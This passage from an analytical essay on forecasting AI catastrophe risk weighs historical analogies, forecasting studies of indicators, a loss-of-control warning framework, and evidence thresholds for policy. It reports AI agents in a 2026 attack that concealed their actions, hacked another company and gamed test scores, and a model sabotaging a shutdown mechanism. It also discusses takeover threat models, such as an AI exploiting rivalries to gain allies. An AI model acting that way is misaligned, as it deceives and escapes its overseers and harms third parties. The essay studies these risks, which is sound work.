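The two outbreaks also gave a rough frequency. They occurred in the 17 years before COVID-19, and at that rate the chance of at least one more in any ten years is 69%. However, a count that starts with an outbreak makes outbreaks look too common. Counting from the mid-1960s, when scientists first identified human coronaviruses, gives two outbreaks in about 54 years and a chance of 31%. That figure is too low if doctors missed earlier outbreaks. Both figures are for another dangerous outbreak, and only some outbreaks become pandemics.

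SARS was a good guide to how COVID-19 would arise, but not to whether isolating patients would stop it. SARS patients were usually most infectious after they had become clearly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them. People with COVID-19 often infected others before they had any symptoms.

The AI incidents of 2026 may have the same strength and the same weakness. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trained in the way companies are likely to train more capable systems, so they are much more relevant than anything from the sixteenth century. But they left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and defences that would work against them might fail against agents that leave no such record.

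*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* warns against taking the comparison with disease too far. Countries have mandatory standards for reporting diseases, and it is clear which national and international bodies receive the reports. AI has no comparable system, so a warning event like SARS could more easily go unrecorded. Even a well-recorded warning may not lead to adequate preparation, given how weakly governments have prepared for the next pandemic since COVID-19.

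### Small forces that conquered empires

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, used the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early 1500s to answer some people's claim that an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined or had some godlike technology. According to his post *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and went on to conquer the empire. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops in the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal within about six years.

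Kokotajlo argues in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the conquistadors' weapons helped but were not overwhelming. Their early guns took around two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards in Mexico gave up metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He sees conquest as largely a matter of diplomacy, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. By the end, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors on his side, many from cities that wanted to end Aztec rule.

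Critics reply that the conquests owed much to smallpox, which killed huge numbers of people and disrupted their governments. Kokotajlo answers that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. That is true, but Afonso mostly captured ports, a smaller achievement than bringing down an empire.

The conquests refute the claim that a group must start out stronger than everyone else to take over. They are less useful for showing how an AI takeover would work. The Spaniards exploited existing divisions, and an AI system could do the same by offering rival companies or governments an advantage over one another. But people have three advantages over an AI system, at least at first, that the Aztecs did not have over Cortés. They built it, they can examine its plans before it acts, and they own the resources it depends on. The summer of 2026 showed that people do not always use these advantages.

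### Two base rates for one question

The conquests also show how hard it is to turn history into a probability, such as how often a small expedition conquered a large state in the Americas. When an audience member asked Kokotajlo about failures, he guessed that six to twelve other parties had wandered around without finding much and then died of starvation or something similar. He also said that no other American empires were as large as those of the Aztecs and the Incas.

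| Reference class | Conquests | Expeditions | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expeditions that reached one of the two great empires | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| All the expeditions he mentioned in the Americas | 2 | 8 to 14 | 14% to 25% |

Laplace's method, with its two imaginary cases, gives 75% for the first class and 19% to 30% for the second. The gap remains large.

A party that starved in the wilderness could reasonably be excluded or included. Its fate is no evidence of whether an empire could have defended itself, but its members did set out to find riches and power and failed. For AI, the class that excludes such parties seems closer if the question is about an agent that has already escaped and found allies. The class that includes them seems closer if the question is about every agent that might try, since many would presumably fail early. Statisticians call this choice the reference-class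 problem. More research on the sixteenth century would not solve it, because the disagreement is about which cases AI resembles.

A wider class of cases would change the answer again. Japan, for example, faced much better-armed Western ships in the 1850s, adopted Western technology and kept its independence. Kokotajlo's choice of cases could also have favoured success, because anyone who searches for conquerors will mostly find people who won. He began with two famous conquerors, predicted there would be others like them, and found Afonso after about twenty minutes of searching. The prediction was a fair test of whether other examples existed.

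### Electricity and "normal technology"

The choice of class matters even more if AI belongs with inventions instead of invaders. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for classing it with inventions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be transformative over decades, as electricity was. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they organised and trained their workers.

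Narayanan and Kapoor think the same delays will apply to AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A program can teach itself chess in a few hours by playing millions of games, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they couldn't safely learn by trial and error. The way past industries became safer also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some confidence. Competition made steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants dangerous, and regulation reduced the danger by making companies bear the costs.

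The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI may be adopted slowly, but attributes this to institutions rather than to the technology. It argues that smartphones and social media, which spread within years, are better comparisons. Its deeper objection is that earlier inventions gave people better tools for acting on their ideas, whereas AI can do the thinking as well. Its own analogue is chess, where the former world champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a person working with a computer would beat a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

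Electricity is a good analogue for how quickly AI will change jobs and productivity, because the delays came from the time people need to reorganise their work. It is a much poorer analogue for loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that the risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI was still testing, and they could do harm without any business first reorganising its work. That is a critical difference in Bartha's terms. The essay also leaves out military AI, so it offers no reassurance about mistakes like the false report on the Chinese ship.

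The relevance discount limits how far electricity's safe history can lower your estimate of the risk from AI. Suppose you start with a 10% risk of catastrophe from AI and think there is an even chance that AI shares whatever made electricity controllable. Even if a technology heading for disaster could not have had electricity's safe history, the likelihood ratio cannot fall below about 0.5, and the risk cannot fall below 5.3%, because electricity's history is not evidence about AI if AI lacks what made electricity controllable.

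In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that people who were disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 moved towards their view. They are right that one product should hardly affect a claim about decades of adoption, but for the same reason an impressive product is weak evidence against that claim. Their predictions about AI's abilities are easier to test. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and they think AI is much easier to control if it is no more capable than people who use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the forecasting prediction among those that are already false or soon will be.

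### Evolution as a model of training

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the training of AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that made more copies of themselves, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. In the same way, they argue, a company could train an AI system to do one thing and get a system with a different goal. Both processes reward results regardless of the motives behind them.

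Human evolution differs greatly from AI training. Natural selection changes genes, and genes build a brain that then learns from its surroundings for years. Training adjusts the connections of an AI model directly, and developers choose what it learns from, test it along the way and retrain it if they dislike what they find. No one was overseeing human evolution to detect and correct the traits that later led people to invent contraception. Developers therefore have a chance to correct a bad goal in an AI model, but only if they can detect it.

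The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the comparison with evolution less well than they appear to. People who use contraception have stopped pursuing what evolution selected for, whereas most of the agents were pursuing a high test score, which is close to what their training had rewarded, and ignoring everything else their developers wanted. Their behavior is evidence that training can go wrong, but not that it goes wrong in the way evolution did. Evidence from AI systems themselves should now count for much more than the analogy does.

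### Humans and other apes

Another common argument is that humans control the future of chimpanzees, although chimpanzees are stronger, and that a more intelligent AI would control ours. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. They also think the important quantity is power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a person is obviously more intelligent than a mouse, even if intelligence has several dimensions, and that people got their tools through intelligence.

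Both points can be true, in which case humans' greater intelligence gave them control over other apes only after many generations had built up knowledge and tools. An AI system would not have to wait as long, because it learns from what people have already written. However, chimpanzees did not create humans, train them or decide what they could access. This difference matters a great deal, because the argument is supposed to show whether the creators of a more intelligent system can keep control of it.

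### Should people stop using analogies?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, thinks people concerned about AI rely on analogies far too much. In *Against most AI risk analogies*, he complains that they judge comparisons by a double standard. He quotes Ajeya Cotra, who rejects a comparison between AI and Google Maps because programmers wrote Google Maps line by line, whereas nobody writes an AI model that way. Barnett agrees with her but asks, "is the chimp analogy really so much better?" He argues that analogies often give the impression that somebody has a specific, credible model of how AI will behave when nobody does.

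Barnett's criticism is strongest against comparisons used to create a mood without identifying a mechanism. It is weaker against an analogy used to answer a particular claim, as Kokotajlo's was, because a counterexample needs to resemble AI only in the respect the claim concerns. His demand for equal treatment also applies to people who dismiss reassuring precedents on the grounds that AI is unlike anything before it. Anyone who rejects the comparison with electricity for that reason should be equally doubtful about comparisons with conquistadors and chimpanzees.

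A poor analogy can do damage even if nobody treats it as proof. Matthijs Maas argues in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (Institute for Law & AI) that the comparisons people choose can strongly affect how the world responds to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, recommend making society more resilient and warn that drastic measures would make things worse if AI is a normal technology, while someone who thinks first of nuclear weapons is more likely to propose treaties and inspections.

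How closely AI resembles a historical analogue does not determine whether a policy based on that analogue would work. Nuclear inspections are possible partly because making the material for a bomb usually takes large plants that are hard to hide. Whether inspections would work for AI depends on how easily a company or government could hide its data centres, not on whether AI is as dangerous as a bomb.

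## Which indicators would change forecasters' minds?

Well-informed people disagree widely about the risk from AI, even though they have seen much the same trends, incidents and analogues. Asking them in advance which events would change their estimates, and by how much, is one way to find out whether more evidence would bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run two studies of this kind.

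### How far an indicator would move an estimate

An indicator's value of information is how far a forecaster expects it to move their estimate, averaged over the cases where it appears and where it doesn't. In the earlier example of a 5% risk, the indicator had a 22% chance of appearing and raising the estimate by 8.6 points, and a 78% chance of not appearing and lowering it by 2.4. The average movement is 0.22 × 8.6 + 0.78 × 2.4, or 3.8 percentage points. This average counts only the size of each movement. If direction is included, the expected rise and fall cancel out, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

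A terrifying event can have very little value of information if it is unlikely to happen. The rare indicator in the same example would raise the estimate from 5% to 51%, but it has only a 0.2% chance of appearing, so the estimate would move by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

FRI uses logarithms instead of percentage points, because its researchers think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, describe the measure. If U is the catastrophe and c is the indicator, the value of information (VOI) is

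VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures how far a new estimate p is from an old estimate q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

They then divide the result by the score of a perfect oracle, which would reveal whether the catastrophe was going to happen. The indicator in the 5% example scores 9% of this maximum. Measured in percentage points, it would score 40%, because it moves the estimate by 3.8 points on average and an oracle would move it by 9.5. The logarithmic score is lower because it gives more weight to one large movement than to several small ones with the same total.

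### Asking experts for better indicators

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions. Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. They then named events that would change their estimate a lot and were at least 10% likely.

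The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters gave forecasts on all of them, at about a minute each, and then spent around 20 minutes each on a shorter list. Eleven experts answered random selections from that list. For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

The table gives average scores, as a percentage of the oracle's, for some of the most informative questions.

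| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
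| Experts think small groups will be able to make a pathogen that could cause extinction | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI investment is high, and safety looks difficult and neglected | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and demonstrably aligned with what people want | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated in detail were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Popular questions about chess-playing language models and AI-made films scored almost zero, meaning that the answers would barely change these forecasters' estimates of extinction risk.

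The ranking within the table is much less reliable. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant, and one person's answer could determine a question's rank. For example, one superforecaster put the chance that AI would shut many people out of banking, voting and so on at 0.5%, but said that this would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. It implies that half of this person's estimated risk of extinction comes from scenarios in which this 1-in-200 event happens by 2030.

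Conditional forecasts are difficult to make. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance and an indicator a 50% chance would contradict themselves by putting extinction above 2% if the indicator appears, because the chance of both happening would then exceed 1%. Forecasters often made this mistake at first, and the researchers had to ask them to revise their answers. In addition, most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years, so there is little evidence that anyone can make such estimates reliably for 2100.

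The two groups could draw opposite conclusions from the same outcome. If there were still no capable and aligned AI system by 2070, the experts' estimates would rise by half on average, while the superforecasters' would fall by a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters would take this as a sign that nobody had built a system that capable, aligned or not.

Several indicators together would have a larger effect. In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four high-scoring events: the million deaths, the mass exclusion, the dangerous pathogens and the power-seeking system. Their average estimate of extinction was 0.94%, and it would rise to about 10% if all four happened. That is still below the 17% the experts gave without assuming any of these events.

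### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts in April and May 2023. The participants debated online and in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. They also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would most change their estimates. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

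The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, but several participants attributed their changes to outside events rather than the debate. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said that policymakers or the public were taking the risk more seriously.

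Each side could summarise the other's main arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap. The cruxes explained little of it either. The best crux for narrowing the gap was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could, outside the laboratory, find effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap.

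Many questions on familiar topics scored worse. For the median person in either group, six questions had no value, including whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the 5% figure with one sceptic and one concerned participant, whose estimates were 22.7 points apart.

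| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | |

These two participants would disagree more if evaluators found the abilities and less if they did not, because the concerned participant would then worry less. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities. This makes the expected gap between the two participants about 21.7 points, one point less than before.

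Conservation of expected evidence explains why the reduction is so small. Each person expects their own estimate to stay the same on average, so if they agreed on the indicator's probability, they would also expect the gap between them to stay the same on average. The expected gap shrinks here only because the sceptic thinks the alarming result is less likely than the concerned participant does. Two people who make the same short-term predictions cannot expect short-term events to settle their disagreement, although a surprising event might still do so.

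A low estimate also limits how much a sceptic can expect it to rise. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. The median sceptic would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, if evaluators found the three abilities, but saw only a 1% chance of that finding. The increase would close less than one percentage point of the gap.

Concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, while sceptics would learn more from new lethal technologies and from AI systems that sought power. The top question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Superforecasters wanted to know what superforecasters would think in 2030, and concerned experts what leading alignment researchers would think. Such a change could reflect new evidence, but it could also spread through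 a group without any.

Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Their estimates of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, counting large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, were much closer, at 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. Many sceptics therefore accept that AI could be very dangerous but expect the danger to come much later, and events before 2030 can provide little evidence about whether they are right.

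Concerned participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics wanted real demonstrations. A commenter on FRI's summary suggested that this difference might result from the positions themselves, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen.

### Where the indicators stood in late 2026

One of the indicators from the interviews appears to have been met in the summer of 2026. It required that, by 2030, a leading company's AI do something its designers did not intend and an inquiry find that it had, or might have, deceived them. Concealment counts as deception. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack found such concealment by OpenAI's agents.

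The superforecasters had given this a 32% chance and the experts 66%, so it favours the experts' short-term judgement by about two to one. On average, the superforecasters had said it would multiply their estimated probability of extinction by 3.2, and the experts by 1.1. Multiplying their average 2023 estimates by those factors would raise the superforecasters' from 0.25% to 0.8% and the experts' from 16.8% to about 18.5%. The gap between the groups would widen slightly, from about 16.6 to 17.7 percentage points, even though the superforecasters would have raised their estimate by a larger factor.

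The power-seeking indicator is harder to judge. It is met only if developers try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost more than $5 million after it does something like hacking or infiltrating important systems. OpenAI's agents did hack another company, and OpenAI shut down the test runs, but stopping a run is arguably different from disabling the model. A panel would have to decide whether the shutdown counts, and its ruling could change the result without any new evidence about AI.

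METR's findings from early 2026 do not meet the conditions of the debate's best crux, because METR thought a determined effort could still shut down any rogue agents. Ajeya Cotra predicts that agents will soon be able to hide inside an AI company. If she is right, the crux could come much closer to being met.

When forecasters say what would change their minds, they are only predicting their own behavior, and the best test is to ask the same people again after the event. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their estimates of the probability of extinction about fourfold, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the two changed their estimates because of news or because they had been thinking through scenarios.

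Even the direction of a change can be hard to predict. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about two AI disasters by 2030, with the second killing more people than the first. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe after such disasters at 37%. When participants spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median was 17%, which was lower than the median if the disasters did not happen. In a reply to a reader, FRI attributed the lower figure mostly to the possibility that a warning shot would make leaders and the public take the risk more seriously. A concerned forecaster could therefore have lowered their estimate after the Hugging Face attack without thinking that AI had become safer.

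### Warning levels without probabilities

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has taken a different approach, borrowed from the intelligence agencies. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, distinguish indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of them. They list seven indicators:

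- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people did not intend,
- manipulation of people,
- deception,
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown,
- acquiring resources without permission,
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere,
- drift, in which a system gradually becomes less aligned.

The framework has warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes repeated incidents or two indicators in the same system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and attempts to correct the system fail.

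Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they write that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments and in real use, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their own definitions. It is difficult to be more precise. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it involved concealment, unauthorised access and harm to another company, which suggests Level 4.

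The indications also differ greatly in how worrying they are. One study found security flaws in about 12% of AI-written code files, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify these flaws as goal misgeneralisation. Human programmers make such flaws too, so they would be common even if AI were never going to escape control. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That is more relevant to loss of control, although clearer instructions made such sabotage less common.

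The definitions of the levels do not include probabilities, so forecasters cannot tell from them how far to raise their estimates when AI reaches a higher level. Suppose AI would reach Level 4 in 90% of the worlds where people eventually lose control. If it would also reach Level 4 in 60% of the safe worlds, reaching it would raise a 5% estimate only to 7.3%. If it would reach Level 4 in only 10% of the safe worlds, the estimate would rise to 32%. FRI's method could help researchers work out how much each level should change the estimate. They would ask forecasters how likely each level is and what their estimate would be if AI reached it.

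## How strong must the evidence be before anyone acts?

Nobody can decide whether to act from a probability alone. Most people would accept a 1% chance of losing a parcel, but 1% was far too high a chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew. The decision also depends on how bad the loss would be, what a precaution costs and how much of the loss it would prevent. A precaution is worthwhile when

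probability × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost

so the lowest probability that justifies it is

threshold = cost / (loss × share prevented)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and a precaution costs 5 units and prevents half the loss. The threshold for acting is then a risk of 5 / (100 × 0.5), or 10%. In the earlier example, the initial risk of 5% is too low to justify the precaution, but the risk rises to 13.6% if the indicator appears, which is high enough. The table compares three policies across the same thousand imagined worlds, 50 of which are heading for catastrophe.

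| Policy | Worlds where people take the precaution | Cost of precautions | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Act if the indicator appears | 220 | 1,100 | 3,500 | 4,600 |
| Always act | 1,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |

Waiting for the indicator costs the least overall, but it leaves people unprotected in 20 of the 50 catastrophes because the indicator never appears in those cases. Of the 220 precautions taken under this policy, 190 are false alarms. A missed catastrophe or a false alarm therefore doesn't prove that people chose the wrong policy.

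False alarms can do other damage, for example by making people ignore the next warning. Acting on the indicator saves 400 units compared with never acting, but that saving would disappear if each of the 190 false alarms did more than about 2.1 units of extra damage.

The rule is hard to apply to human extinction because people disagree about the size of the loss. For someone who treats the loss as unlimited, the threshold is zero, so any precaution with the slightest chance of helping seems justified, even if it conflicts with another.

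### The cost of waiting

The example assumes that the precaution works as well after the indicator appears as it did before. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments can count on this with AI. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which AI capabilities advance quickly but evidence about the risks emerges slowly. If governments act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

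Whether to wait depends on how much of the loss a late precaution would still prevent. Suppose a cheaper precaution costs 3 units and prevents 80% of the loss when taken early. The threshold is then 3.75%, so a 5% risk is enough to justify acting at once, at an average cost of 4 units per world, including remaining losses. Waiting for the indicator would cost only about 3.3 units if the precaution still prevented 80% of the loss by then, because it would be unnecessary in most worlds, but 4.8 units if it prevented only 30%. Waiting is better only if the late precaution would still prevent more than about 55% of the loss.

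Two people who agree that the risk is 5% can still disagree about whether to wait for more evidence, if one expects delay to weaken precautions faster than the other does. Waiting also doesn't guarantee better evidence, because AI models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested.

### Should policy wait for evidence?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argued that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. The threshold rule supports this standard when a policy is expensive, because the probability needed to justify a policy rises with its cost.

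Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also easier for researchers to measure than others, and there is no record of harms that have not yet happened.

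Industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues cite a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also complain that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that it did not list. The article was later updated with a note that some of them had other affiliations. Those ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

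Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is the first kind of rule, and a compulsory nutrition label is the second. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce labels, because labels produce knowledge and usually cost much less.

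They list 15 of these less burdensome measures, including registering powerful models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had nine fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one.

In the earlier example, acting on the indicator saves 400 units across the thousand worlds if everyone can see it. If companies notice half of the signs and publish half of those, the saving falls to 100 units. A reporting rule that made every sign public would be worth up to 300 units, or 0.3 units per world. That is small compared with the 5 units the precaution costs, but it could easily exceed the cost of complying with the rule.

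The two groups agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues say the proposal gave regulators no particular role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, asks policymakers to set up reporting by leading developers to generate evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also counts simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, so governments can have evidence before anyone is hurt.

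Transparency may still be too little for someone who already thinks the danger is high. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that governments should start with transparency laws, which would provide the evidence for stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he warns of a catastrophe for civilisation but proposes policies that seem designed for a much safer world. The objection is fair if his estimate of the risk is already above the threshold for stricter rules. But if he thinks nobody yet knows which strict rules would work, he would expect them to prevent only a small share of the loss, and starting with transparency makes more sense.

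### When is an intervention extraordinary?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the case against drastic measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call a government intervention more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- it restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated,
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm,
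- it bypasses normal democratic procedures.

One view is that the more extraordinary an intervention is, the stronger its justification should be. This view does not rule out all precaution, which matters here because any measure against an unprecedented catastrophe is precautionary.

Much of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is that restrictions on AI would not work for long. Nuclear controls rely on the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would need increasingly strict controls, such as licences for new models. Kapoor and Narayanan compare this to encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials eventually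 removed the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

In the threshold rule, these claims concern the cost of a restriction and the share of the loss it prevents. If a ban cost 5 units and prevented only 4% of the 100-unit loss, the threshold would be 125%, so even a certain catastrophe would not justify the ban. Someone could therefore agree with Kapoor and Narayanan about a ban and still think a catastrophe is likely.

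Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals find their software flaws before attackers do and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. They admit that governments have been bad at this kind of work, which needs money and cooperation between many agencies.

The essay's best example is the internet. People learned to defend computers against viruses and worms without restricting access to computers, although for a time teenagers could bring down major websites. That history is reassuring about attacks people can recover from, but much less so about a catastrophe. The essay is also mainly about people who misuse AI, which was not the problem in the Hugging Face attack. Controls on how a company runs its own tests do not require restricting who can use a released model.

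The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) favours a middle course it calls "optionality": building the capacity to act before committing to a policy. A government that already had trained inspectors and legal access to company records could respond to a warning within weeks. In the earlier calculation, this faster response would increase the share of the loss that a late precaution prevents, making it less dangerous to wait.

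### Thresholds fixed in advance

Companies and governments can also decide how to act before they know what the evidence will show. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive may still agree on how to respond if it does. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they would manage risks as their models improved.

A threshold has little effect if crossing it requires little action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a shared threshold for AI that could help people without expertise create biological threats. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says the threshold should mainly inform decisions about further assessments or safeguards, so crossing it would not automatically require anyone to stop anything.

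Companies can also rewrite their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) is a voluntary framework, and three new versions of it took effect between late April and early July 2026. Revisions can improve a policy, but they make it harder for outsiders to rely on any particular version.

The same policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. In a financial filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier the company had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. He sees no contradiction, since the assessment was about one model and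 the filing was about where the research was heading.

Observation alone could hardly have settled the matter. METR roughly estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 or 1.8, slightly below the threshold. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

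A good reason to include expectations in a threshold is that safeguards take time to build. Suppose people want new safeguards in place before AI agents can complete tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours, and the safeguards take six months to build. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, agents' time horizon would grow about 3.2-fold in that time. If people started building only when agents reached 167 hours, agents would reach about 530 hours by the time the safeguards were ready. To finish in time, people would have to start when agents reached about 53 hours.

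Outsiders can't check an expectation as they can check a measurement, and a company could use optimistic expectations to postpone action, but in this case Anthropic's expectations led it to declare the threshold met sooner. Amodei's position on stopping development is less definite. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes him as saying that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In the quoted promise, he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

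### What makes a warning effective?

People may do nothing even when the evidence is strong enough. Some advocates of halting AI development doubt that a disaster would persuade governments to act, and have set out what a warning would need to achieve. It would have to:

- come early enough for people to respond,
- make a strong emotional impression,
- happen suddenly, so that people don't get used to it gradually,
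- surprise the people it needs to persuade,
- look to them like the result of AI,
- turn them against further AI development instead of making them want more of it,
- find a workable policy ready, with supporters in a position to promote it.

COVID-19 was a disaster that did not prompt enough action. It caused between 15 million and 35 million more deaths than normal, but governments have since done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or stop viruses spreading through the air in buildings. A pandemic that someone started with AI's help could be an even less effective warning about AI. People still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, so they might never establish that AI had played a part. AI would probably also help scientists develop treatments, which could make people want more of it.

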